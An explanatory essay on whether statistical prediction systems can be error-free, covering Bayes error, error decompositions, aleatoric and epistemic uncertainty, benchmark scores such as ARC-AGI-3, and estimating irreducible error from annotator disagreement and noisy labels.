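# Whether Statistical Prediction Systems Can Ever Be Error-Free

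## What would count as an error-free prediction system?

A statistical prediction system is a computer program that uses examples with known answers to guess the answers in new cases. Spam filters, credit scores, many weather forecasts and programs that read medical scans work this way. People choose the program's general form and supply the examples, and a numerical procedure determines the rest. These systems make mistakes, though very few on some tasks. Whether they could ever make none depends heavily on what "error-free" means, because people use the word for at least four claims of very different strength.

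### Training and testing a classifier

A program that sorts chest scans into two classes, diseased and healthy, is an example of a classifier, a rule that assigns each input to one of a set of classes. Here the input is a scan, and its label is the correct class. To build the classifier, developers collect perhaps 10,000 scans for which doctors have already settled the diagnosis. They then choose a family of rules with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A modern neural network has millions of them or more. For any setting of the parameters, the program turns the brightness values in a scan into a number *p* between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the patient is diseased.

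Training also needs a measure of how bad a guess is, called the loss. A common choice, log loss, equals −ln *p* when the patient is diseased and −ln(1 − *p*) when the patient is healthy. If the patient is diseased, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 gives about 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The training procedure computes the average loss over the examples, changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would lower it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then set a threshold for *p*, such as 0.5, above which the program flags a scan. A hospital more worried about missed disease than false alarms would set the threshold lower, and would probably accept more mistakes in total in order to miss fewer cases.

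Doing well on the training examples proves little. A program that stored all 10,000 scans with their diagnoses would make no mistakes on them but would be useless for the next patient. Developers therefore use a held-out test, in which they keep some labelled scans out of training and count the mistakes on those.

The held-out test is a way of estimating something that nobody can observe directly. Suppose that scans and diagnoses turn up at the hospital with certain fixed probabilities: healthy young adults this often, early tumours that often, and so on through every combination of image and diagnosis. Those probabilities together make up the distribution. The error rate of a classifier *f* is the probability that it is wrong on a case drawn at random from that distribution:

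error rate of *f* = P(*f*(X) ≠ Y),

where X is the scan and Y its true label. If *f* gets 20 of 1,000 held-out scans wrong, the estimate of its error rate is 2%, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's own random miss) of about 0.4 percentage points.

That calculation assumes, as most machine learning theory does, that the training and test cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Independence fails if the training and test sets contain different scans of the same patient, and the program can then score well by recognizing the patient's ribcage. The distribution changes when the hospital buys a new scanner, or when a second hospital with different patients adopts the program. A difference between the distribution in training and the one in use is called distribution shift.

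### Four claims that share the name "error-free"

The weakest claim is that a program made no mistakes on a particular finite test. A program that does make mistakes can still pass such a test. If the scan program's true error rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance that it makes no mistakes on a test of 500 scans is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. It takes far more than 500 cases to show that errors are rare.

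ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so an AI system has to work out both the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, scores the systems, and its *Results* lists a score of 100.00% for OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, dated 17 November 2026. A game-playing agent is more complicated than a classifier, but this is also a claim of full marks on a limited list of tasks, and such a claim can leave a lot unstated.

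The same model scored 70.3% on the same test under ARC Prize's standard setup, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the model's predecessor, describes the two setups. Under the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup uses the provider's own software, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and condenses long histories. The predecessor's best score rose from 62.7% under the standard setup to 99.9% under the adapted one. The 100% score therefore applies to the model combined with particular software, and anyone who uses the model without that software can't rely on it.

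ARC Prize scores a system on whether it finishes a game and how many actions it needs compared with human players. An agent exploring an unknown game has to try things out, so a full score need not mean that every move was good. ARC Prize also describes the games as deterministic and closed-ended, and says they lack the complexity of the real world.

Results on messier work look different. One benchmark, AA-AnalystAgent, tests how well models extract and combine figures from real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Its average accuracy on a single attempt could be between 62.5% and roughly 91%, depending on whether it fails on the same questions every time. When a system's answers vary from run to run, a perfect score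 doesn't even establish that it would get a perfect score on the same questions again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted, a weakness that no closed-ended game would reveal.

A test counts a mistake whenever a program's answer differs from the label the testers recorded, so a program that agrees with the doctors on all 500 scans has also repeated any misdiagnoses they made. Faulty labels may also affect scores on ARC-AGI-1, an older test on which ten entries in ARC Prize's list, from three companies, score exactly 98.5%. A few of its tasks may have wrong or ambiguous answers, or they may be hard for all these models in the same way; it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

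A much stronger claim is that the error rate on a fixed distribution is zero. This covers every case the hospital's distribution could produce, whether or not it appeared in a test. If the error rate is exactly zero, the probability of any mistake in an endless series of independent draws from that distribution is also zero. By contrast, an error rate of one in a million gives about a 63% chance of at least one mistake over a million scans, and that chance approaches 100% as the number of scans grows. Whether zero is attainable depends on the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on the given distribution with the given inputs.

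A program with a zero error rate can still be wrong on some inputs. Suppose the hospital treats only adults. Children's scans then have probability zero under its distribution, so a program could misread every one of them and still have an error rate of zero there. That rate would be correct for the hospital's current patients, but the program would misread the scans of any children the hospital later admitted.

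A system that gave the correct answer on every possible input would close that gap. The number of possible greyscale images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, is about 2.4 million digits long, so nobody could check them one by one. Most of those images look like static, and it isn't clear that "diseased" or "healthy" is the right label for static. Anyone who claims that a system is correct on every input has to say first what the correct answer is for each one, including the senseless ones.

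Alan Turing's remark on infallible machines is about this kind of universal correctness. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. He was answering an objection from mathematical logic, not stating a law that all intelligent systems must err. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to give an answer. According to the objection, a human mathematician would keep looking for new methods and eventually decide. Turing replied that the machine could instead be allowed to give occasional wrong answers, and that mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques. He thought people should be as forgiving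 of the machine as they are of the mathematician. He added that the theorems leave open how much intelligence a machine could show without any claim to infallibility.

The logical obstacle Turing had in mind depends on an infinite supply of formulas. The number of possible scans of a fixed size is finite, so if each has a settled label, a big enough table could in principle list them all correctly. His remark therefore doesn't show that a scan reader must make mistakes. An argument for that conclusion would need other grounds, such as information missing from the scans or limits on what can be learned from a limited set of examples.

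The remaining claim is that the system never makes a mistake in actual use. Correctness on every possible input doesn't guarantee this, because the correct answers can change. For example, a toy scanner produces images of four pixels, each either dark or light, so there are 16 possible images. The clinic counts a patient as diseased if at least two pixels are dark, and a table with 16 rows gives the right answer every time. Then new medical guidance raises the cut-off to three dark pixels. The table now mislabels the six images with exactly two dark pixels, although nobody has changed the program and no new kind of image has appeared. A more ordinary failure occurs when a clerk attaches a scan to the wrong patient's file. The program reads the image correctly, but the patient still gets a false result.

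The claim that a system has never made a mistake in use also covers only past cases. A hospital that switches its program off after ten correct answers could truthfully say this, but the claim would be worthless to a buyer, who needs a justified expectation about future patients. That expectation requires some assumption linking future patients to those in the records. If the distribution of cases never changed, a zero error rate would be enough to justify that expectation, but hospitals, diseases and scanners do change.

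### Wrong predictions and wrong probabilities

In all four claims, an error is a wrong label. But many systems give a probability, as the scan program does before anyone applies a threshold, and the standard for a wrong probability is different. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, a dry day doesn't refute the forecast, because it gave dry weather a 30% chance. A single day can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

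A long run of forecasts can fail, though. Suppose the forecaster has given a 70% chance of rain on 1,000 days. If that probability was right each time and the days were independent, it should have rained on about 700 of them, give or take 15 or so. If it rained on only 400, the probabilities were wrong. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. It should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses.

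Good calibration does not guarantee useful forecasts. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells residents nothing about any particular day. Suppose also that a barometer reading divides the days into two groups, with a 90% chance of rain on a quarter of days and a 10% chance on the rest, which still averages 30%. A forecaster who uses the barometer to say 90% or 10% is also perfectly calibrated, and far more useful. Log loss, which is lower for better forecasts, averages about 0.61 for the constant forecast and 0.33 for the one with the barometer.

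When the residents demand a yes or no, the constant forecaster must always answer "dry" and is wrong on 30% of days. The forecaster with the barometer answers "rain" on days when the forecast chance of rain is 90% and "dry" on the others, and is wrong on 10% of days. This second forecaster's probabilities are all exactly right given the barometer reading, so no better use of that reading would reduce the error rate.

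## Why do some errors remain however good the model is?

The forecaster with the barometer is wrong on one day in ten because days with the same reading don't all turn out the same. The same problem arises whenever identical inputs come with different labels. Suppose a university has 1,000 students whose records are identical, and 800 of them finish their degree. A deterministic rule that uses only the record must make the same prediction for all of them. Predicting that they will finish is wrong for 200 students, and predicting that they will drop out is wrong for 800. A bigger model can't get below 200 errors, because nothing in the record separates the students who finish from those who don't.

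Guessing doesn't help either. A rule that predicts "will drop out" for a random share *q* of the students makes 200(1 − *q*) + 800*q* = 200 + 600*q* mistakes on average, which is lowest when *q* is zero.

### The best possible classifier

Real records seldom match exactly, but the same argument works with probabilities in place of counts. Write η(x) for the probability that a case with input x belongs to class 1. A classifier that answers "1" at x is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and one that answers "0" is wrong with probability η(x). The better answer is the more probable class, and it is wrong with the smaller of the two probabilities. Since the answer at one input places no restriction on the answer at another, a rule that picks the more probable class everywhere has the lowest error rate of all. This rule is the Bayes classifier, and its error rate is the Bayes error:

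Bayes error = E[min{η(X), 1 − η(X)}],

where E stands for the average over inputs drawn from the distribution. For the students the smaller probability is 0.2 throughout, so the Bayes error is 20%. With more than two classes, one minus the largest class probability replaces the minimum. The formula doesn't mention any trained model, which is why Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, could base an estimate of the Bayes error on it without training one.

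If a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier at input x, its probability of error there is higher by |2η(x) − 1|. This difference is 0.6 for the students but only 0.02 where η(x) is 0.51, so mistakes about close calls add little error. A model can even have badly wrong probabilities and still reach the Bayes error, provided each one falls on the same side of one half as η(x).

The Bayes error is zero when the input determines the label, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. The four-pixel scanner met this condition before the guidance changed, since each of its 16 images had one right answer. Even a little overlap between the labels makes the Bayes error positive. If one patient in 10,000 has a scan that fits both diagnoses equally well, the error is 1 in 20,000.

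### How better inputs lower the limit

Suppose half of a clinic's patients are healthy and half diseased, and the clinic takes one blood measurement from each. Healthy patients' values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and diseased patients' values follow the same curve centered at 2. The curves cross at 1, so the Bayes classifier labels patients diseased above 1 and healthy below it. It misclassifies healthy patients whose values are more than one standard deviation above the healthy mean, which is 15.9% of them. It also misclassifies 15.9% of diseased patients, whose values are more than one standard deviation below the diseased mean, so the Bayes error is 15.9%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 would cut false alarms to 6.7% but increase missed cases to 30.9%, for an overall error rate of 18.8%.

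Now the clinic adds a second measurement of the same quality, with noise independent of the first's. The best rule averages the two values and compares the result with 1. Averaging leaves the centres at 0 and 2 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√2, so the threshold is √2 standard deviations from each centre. With *n* such measurements the distance is √*n* standard deviations, and the Bayes error is Φ(−√*n*), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the general formula for two bell curves of equal shape, of which this is a special case.

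| Independent measurements | Bayes error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 7.9% |
| 4 | 2.3% |
| 9 | 0.13% |
| 25 | 0.00003% |

The error never reaches zero, because the tails of a bell curve never end. But the lowest possible error depends on how many measurements a clinic has, so 15.9% is not a fixed property of the disease. It is the minimum for a clinic with one measurement, and having nine can reduce the error more than a hundredfold.

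The improvement depends heavily on the noise being independent across measurements. If the noise in every pair of measurements has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all come from the same blood sample, even infinitely many measurements only reduce the Bayes error to 7.9%, the same as two measurements with independent noise.

Processing the measurement the clinic already has doesn't lower the limit. Theisen and colleagues prove that a reversible transformation of the inputs leaves the Bayes error unchanged, since anyone could undo it and apply the old rule. An irreversible transformation can lose information but can't add any. A transformation may still make learning much easier or harder. Encrypting a set of scans with a secret key is reversible, so the Bayes error stays the same, but the scans would be little more than noise to a practical learner without the key. *From Entropy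 to Epiplexity* (2026) discusses measures of randomness based on how unpredictable data are to an observer with limited computing time. The lowest error such an observer can reach can be well above the Bayes error.

### Groups that differ, cases that don't

A statistical test can often detect a difference between two groups even when nobody can tell which group a given member belongs to. In *Score Distributions, Not Cells*, Marrakchi, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026) call two classes distinguishable if a test on samples from each detects a difference, and separable if a single case reliably reveals its class. Their example moves the two bell curves much closer together, to centres of 0 and 0.2. The best threshold is then 0.1 and the Bayes error is 46%, hardly better than a coin toss. Yet with 1,000 cases from each class, the gap between the two sample averages is typically about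 4.5 times its standard error, so a test will almost always detect it. More cases make the estimated averages more precise, but the curves still overlap just as much and the Bayes error stays at 46%.

In the same paper, Marrakchi and colleagues test this on cancer cells. The data record gene activity in millions of single cells, each from a population exposed to one of 379 chemicals or to none. Three classifiers of increasing size, trained to identify the treatment from a single cell, were right for 18.5% to 31.0% of cells, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. The researchers then averaged each classifier's probabilities over all the test cells with the same treatment and chose the treatment with the highest average. This correctly identified 97.6% to 100% of the treatments, all of which were in the training data.

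Averaging works here for the same reason that extra blood measurements help. In the bell-curve example with centres 0 and 0.2, the error for a batch of *n* cases from one class is Φ(−0.1√*n*), so a batch of 900 has an error of 0.13%, the same as nine good measurements gave. But this requires every case in the batch to have the same label, as cells in a dish do when they all receive the same treatment. A hospital can't average over the patients in a waiting room to find out who is ill, because they don't share a diagnosis.

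Marrakchi and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on single cells to overlap, because larger models gained so little. Overlap probably does explain most of it. Still, accuracy at the higher dose rose from 23.9% for the simplest model to 31.0% for the largest, and a plateau across three models doesn't rule out a better one.

### What the rest of the error consists of

A trained model usually does worse than the limit, and the excess has parts of its own. They are easiest to separate when the prediction is a number and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Suppose students with a certain record get grades that average μ, with variance σ². The model's prediction *f* for them depends on which examples happened to be in its training sample, so over all the samples it might have received, *f* has an average and a variance too. The expected squared error on a new student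 with that record is

E[(Y − *f*)²] = σ² + (E[*f*] − μ)² + Var(*f*).

This follows from splitting the error Y − *f* into three parts: the student's distance from the group average, Y − μ; the model's systematic error, μ − E[*f*]; and the variation due to the training sample, E[*f*] − *f*. Squaring the sum also produces cross terms, but these average to zero because the new student's deviation is independent of the training sample and both random parts have mean zero. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the remaining terms irreducible error, squared bias and variance. If μ is 3.0, σ² is 0.5, and the predictions average 2.8 with variance 0.1, the expected squared error is 0.5 + 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.64, of which perfect learning would remove 0.14.

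For classifiers the usual split is

error rate = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error.

Approximation error is the gap in error rate between the Bayes classifier and the best rule in the family the developers chose. Estimation error is the gap between that best rule and the one found in training. For example, a disease might either raise or lower a hormone. Healthy patients' values centre on 0, half of the diseased patients' on −4 and the other half's on 4, all with variance 1, and half of all patients are diseased. The Bayes classifier flags values below −2.17 or above 2.17 and has an error rate of 3.2%. If the developers allow only one cut-off, the lowest possible error rate is 26.6%, because the rule misses nearly all the diseased patients on the other side. The approximation error is therefore 23.4 percentage points. If a small training sample then puts the cut-off at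 3, the error rate rises to 29.0%, which adds 2.4 points of estimation error. More examples would remove only the estimation error, at a speed that depends on the family of rules. Allowing a second cut-off would remove the approximation error.

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns against treating the two decompositions as the same, although they are similar. Bias concerns the average prediction over many training samples, whereas approximation error concerns the best single rule in the family, whether or not training tends to find it. The paper also cites a textbook definition that includes the Bayes error in the approximation error, so the term's meaning varies between sources. Bias and variance don't carry over directly to error rates, because an error in a predicted probability changes the predicted class only if it moves the probability across one half. *Making Early Predictions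 of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) reports considerable debate over how to define bias and variance for classifiers, and adopts a version in which the noise term is the expected loss of the Bayes classifier.

### Why identical inputs have different labels

The most obvious cause is that the input lacks something relevant. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for causes of prediction error in a long-running study of American families with children born around 2000. Hundreds of researchers had already used the study's data to predict life outcomes, including children's average grades at age 15. To predict the grades, they had 12,942 items of information per child, collected up to age 9, and 2,121 children to train on. The best model scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means predicting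 the training average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose child had done far better or worse than that model predicted.

One girl, Lola (the names are pseudonyms), had a grade average of 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, against a prediction of 3.04. In a difficult period for her mother, an elderly neighbour had got Lola ready for school each morning, and Lola had got into a better school by using her grandparents' address. The survey could have recorded these facts but did not. In other cases the decisive event happened after the children were surveyed at age nine, so the survey could not have included it. Charles, who attended an online school, spent the one term that counted working in the basement, where he often played video games. He reported an average of 1.75, against a prediction of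 3.15.

Inputs can also be imprecise, like the noisy blood measurement. At age 9, Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Her survey answer put her in the same category as children whose mothers were merely distant. Her predicted average was 2.71, and her actual average was 1.25.

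These explanations are persuasive, but they were made after the fact and come from families chosen largely because the predictions had failed. They don't show how much of the total error comes from overlap. The score of 0.19 doesn't show this either, because a model with so many inputs, trained on so few children, will also have a large learning error.

Inconsistent labels are another source of overlap. Ishida and colleagues point out that even medical specialists can disagree about the correct label for an image. Suppose seven doctors in ten would call a certain scan diseased, and the hospital records the opinion of whoever is on duty. Even the best possible prediction would then disagree with the record 30% of the time, although the patient either has the disease or doesn't. Using biopsy results as labels would remove this disagreement, but no comparable test exists for a question such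 as whether a joke is offensive. A misdiagnosis that every doctor would make adds no overlap, because the recorded labels would all agree.

Finally, the process that produces the outcome may involve chance. The clearest candidates come from quantum physics. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) describes a public service that extracts random numbers from measurements on entangled particles and publishes them in blocks of 512 bits. The researchers can certify that the source was unpredictable beforehand, given the physical assumptions behind the test. If the bits are effectively fair, a program that predicts them will be wrong about half the time, whatever data it was given beforehand. Few everyday prediction tasks can be certified this way, and what looks like chance in them may well come from missing information.

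### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles only the question about the word.

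In a classifier, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about η(x), and aleatoric uncertainty is what remains even when η(x) is known exactly. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines the aleatoric part as the variance of the outcome given the input and counts everything else as epistemic. For a 0-or-1 label, this variance is η(x)(1 − η(x)), which is zero at exactly the inputs where the Bayes classifier can't be wrong.

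The division between irreducible error and learning error depends on which inputs the model uses. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that more examples of the same sort can't reduce the aleatoric part, while measuring additional features can. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes that overlap on one feature and separate completely once a second is added. They also point out that a model with more features needs more data to fit. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023), a working-paper version of the family study, explains that "more data" can mean more people or more facts about each person. Adding people reduces only the learning error. Adding facts reduces the irreducible error but may increase the learning error, so the total error can rise or fall.

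Even the uncertainty in a coin toss may not be irreducible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. Similarly, when a user asks a chatbot an ambiguous question, the conversation so far doesn't determine the right answer, but the chatbot could ask a follow-up question. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a post on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, uses this case to argue that the same uncertainty is reducible or irreducible depending on whether one allows for a follow-up question. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining, not a property of the world".

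The choice of model also affects which errors count as irreducible. Some definitions class an error as aleatoric if the best model in the chosen family would still make it with unlimited data. In the hormone example, they would treat the 23.4 points from the missing second cut-off as irreducible, although a slightly more flexible program removes them. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, argue that current methods for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty neglect this model bias. ICLR Blogposts also cites tests of twelve methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so inputs that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. A developer who relied on such estimates to decide whether to collect more data could easily be misled.

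In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) think that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can't cover all the quantities researchers want to discuss. They propose starting from a decision and its loss, and defining reducible uncertainty as the part expected to disappear with endless new data. This definition gives a definite answer only after one specifies the loss, the learning method and the way of gathering data. They add that because nobody has endless data, it is usually more useful to estimate how much the next batch will reduce uncertainty.

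The Bayes error is still a definite number once the inputs, labels and distribution are fixed, whatever we call the uncertainty. It is harder to know which inputs might one day be available, and confident answers often come to look premature. Meteorologists, for example, long held that small errors in the starting data grow so fast that detailed weather forecasts must fail after about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a weather model that learns from past data, to bring its forecasts closer to the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86% over 732 forecasts for 2020. In a smaller set tuned against 32 days of weather, some forecasting skill lasted to day 33.

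Vonich and Hakim could make those forecasts only in hindsight, because they needed the later weather to find the right starting conditions. Some of the adjustments also seem to have compensated for GraphCast's faults, since the same starting conditions reduced a second model's error by only 21% at best. The result weakens the case for treating two weeks as a limit set by the atmosphere, but for these reasons it doesn't show that better instruments would extend useful forecasts to a month.

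Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that the ultimate limit to prediction is unknowable. To find out how predictable an outcome is, we would have to remove every error due to the model, the inputs and the measurement of the outcome, and we could never confirm that none remained. This seems right for the limit over all conceivable inputs. For a fixed set of inputs, the limit is easier to estimate, because several independent labels for the same case give at least some idea of how often even the best answer would be wrong.

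## How much error is irreducible in real tasks?

A held-out test puts only an upper limit on the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. If a model is wrong on 4% of cases, the Bayes error could be anywhere from zero to 4%. Better models can lower this limit, but showing that some error must remain requires evidence about the cases themselves. The most direct evidence is disagreement between independent labels for the same input.

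### What disagreement between annotators reveals

Suppose ten people look at four blurred images and say whether each one shows an animal. They answer yes 10, 9, 6 and 0 times. If those shares are the true probabilities, the more popular answer is wrong 0%, 10%, 40% and 0% of the time, which averages 12.5%. Ishida and colleagues estimate the Bayes error in just this way:

estimated Bayes error = (1/*n*) Σ min{*c*ᵢ, 1 − *c*ᵢ},

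where *n* is the number of cases and *c*ᵢ is the probability that case *i* belongs to class 1. Researchers call such a probability a soft label, whereas a hard label simply names a class. The calculation doesn't even need the inputs. A hospital could apply it to its doctors' stated confidence without storing anything else about the patients.

If the soft labels are exact, the estimate lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(8*n*)) of the Bayes error with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.7 percentage points, however complicated the inputs are. But soft labels that are even close to exact are hard to get.

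Ishida and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck. A companion dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains labels from around 50 people for each test image. They regrouped the ten classes into two in four different ways, such as animals against artefacts. In all four versions, a vision transformer, a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, had a lower test error than the estimated Bayes error, which would be impossible if both errors were for the same task.

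The transformer's error probably fell below the estimate because the two sets of labels came from different procedures. The creators of CIFAR-10 searched the web for terms such as "cat", shrank the pictures they found, and asked people only to remove the wrong ones. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken image and had to choose among ten classes, so they disagreed more often. Their disagreement measured how hard it is to predict an annotator's answer, whereas the transformer was tested on predicting the original label. The researchers had first suspected that the model had fitted the peculiarities of the test set, which contains copies and near-copies of training images. Its error rose slightly when the duplicates were replaced and much more on a fresh set of similar images, but it stayed below the estimate in both cases.

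To make the comparison fair, Ishida and colleagues drew a new test label for each image at random from the annotators' answers, and repeated this 20 times. The transformer's error was then equal to the estimate or slightly above it. They conclude that it has reached, or is about to reach, the Bayes error for these labels. But this doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because no classifier's error could be lower on average when the test labels are drawn from the same answers used to compute the estimate. If 80% of annotators label an image "animal", a classifier that predicts "animal" is wrong in 20% of draws, and one that predicts "artefact" is wrong in 80%. The result shows that the transformer predicts the majority label for nearly every image.

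In the first comparison, the transformer predicted the small images' original labels more accurately than the annotators' disagreement suggested was possible. People aren't ideal classifiers, so their disagreement can overstate the Bayes error when the labels come from another source.

Ishida and colleagues collected multiple annotations themselves for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. They grouped shirts, dresses, coats, pullovers and T-shirts into one class and everything else into the other. A standard 18-layer network was wrong on 3.85% of labels drawn from the annotations, compared with an estimated Bayes error of 3.48%. About nine tenths of its error therefore came from disagreement among annotators. The remaining 0.37 points look reducible, since the researchers chose a simple network and made no special effort to tune it.

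Their third task was to predict whether ICLR, the machine learning conference, would accept a paper. Reviewers score each submission and state how confident they are. The researchers averaged each paper's scores, weighted by confidence, and fitted an S-shaped curve to convert the average into a probability of acceptance. The estimated Bayes error was 6.8% for 2017, peaked at 9.6% for 2022, and was 8.0% for 2023. The calculation treats the chair's decision as random, with that probability of acceptance. Chairs also read the reviews, the discussion and often the paper, so someone with access to those could probably predict the decisions better. The estimates are therefore a limit only for a predictor that sees nothing but the average score.

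### Two ways for soft labels to mislead

When each case has only a few votes, the estimate comes out too low, though much less so for clear images than for ambiguous ones. Suppose people split evenly over an image, and three of them vote. The vote is either 3–0 or 2–1, so the minority share is zero or one third. It averages 25%, although the true figure is 50%. With 50 voters, the average rises to about 44%.

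Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that this bias is always downward and tighten the bound on its size. For the two-class CIFAR-10 task, the earlier bound was 55.7 percentage points, which is useless because the Bayes error can't exceed 50%. The new bound is 0.28 points, assuming that the Bayes error is no higher than the transformer's test error of 0.05%. This is still more than five times the transformer's error rate.

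Calibrated soft labels can also make the estimate too high. The estimator would give a Bayes error of 30% for the constant 30% rain forecasts from the first section, although using the barometer reduces the error to 10%. Ushio and colleagues give an extreme example in which two equally common classes are completely separate and every case has the soft label 0.5. These labels are perfectly calibrated because half the cases belong to each class, but the estimated Bayes error is 50% and the true one is zero.

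The estimate can be too high when different cases share one label. A case with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1 each have an unavoidable error of 10%, but giving both a label of 0.5 raises the estimated error to 50%. Averaging probabilities this way never lowers the estimated error, so perfectly calibrated labels give an estimate that is, on average, at or above the Bayes error. The conference figures have this weakness because papers with the same average score are given the same probability, however different their reviews are.

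Ushio and colleagues offer a remedy with a weaker assumption, which is that the soft labels rank the cases in the right order, even if they distort the true probabilities. Their method, isotonic calibration, also uses one hard label per case. It sorts the cases by soft label, then finds the probabilities that never decrease along that order and have the smallest total squared difference from the hard labels. If three cases have soft labels 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and hard labels 0, 1 and 0, the new probabilities are 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

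If the ranking is right, the estimate approaches the Bayes error as the number of cases grows. The guaranteed limit on the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/3), so making it ten times smaller can take a thousand times as many cases. The method can't correct the soft labels that are all 0.5, because they don't rank the cases. In simulations with a known answer and no added voting noise, the estimates were almost exact when fewer than about 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order. In a real task, nobody can check the order directly without knowing the probabilities.

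Ishida and colleagues tried putting a trained network's own probabilities into the formula on four artificial problems, and for three of them the estimated irreducible error tended to be too low. Neural networks are often overconfident, which makes a task look easier than it is.

Since nobody knows the true Bayes error of a real dataset, comparing estimators on one takes some ingenuity. Ushio and colleagues use a procedure called FeeBee, which adds a known amount of noise to the labels. With probability ρ, it replaces a label with the result of a fair coin toss. The Bayes error must then become

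ρ/2 + (1 − ρ) × (original Bayes error).

The original Bayes error is unknown, but it lies between zero and the error of the best available model. If that model's error is 4% and ρ is 0.5, the new Bayes error must be between 25% and 27%. FeeBee penalizes an estimator by how far its estimate falls outside this range, averaged over many values of ρ.

Scores, where lower is better, varied widely by method. Isotonic calibration scored 0.0031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0024 on Fashion-MNIST, while beta calibration scored 0.024 and 0.088. Sorting the soft labels into 25 bins gave the best score on CIFAR-10, 0.0025, but a mediocre 0.0083 on Fashion-MNIST. FeeBee is more useful for identifying bad estimators than for confirming good ones, because an estimator that always put the original Bayes error at zero and correctly added ρ/2 for the noise would stay within the band and get a perfect score.

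### Wrong labels in test sets

Mistakes in the recorded labels also limit how low the measured error can go. Ushio and colleagues describe two perfectly separate classes in which each label is wrong with a fixed probability ν, independently of the input. The Bayes error measured against the recorded labels is ν if ν is below one half, even though a classifier could identify the true class every time.

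Now suppose a two-class model has a true error rate *e*, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labelling mistakes. The test counts an error when exactly one of the two is wrong, so

measured error = *e*(1 − ν) + (1 − *e*)ν = *e* + ν(1 − 2*e*).

With 3% of labels wrong, a model that is truly wrong 1% of the time has a measured error of 3.94%, and a perfect model has a measured error of 3%. Anyone who knows ν can reverse the formula and recover *e*. But the correction fails if the model and the annotators make the same mistakes. For example, a test of 1,000 scans might include 30 early tumours labelled "healthy" because doctors routinely overlook them. A model trained on similar labels may overlook them too and score 100%, while a better model that finds every tumour scores 97% and is ranked below it.

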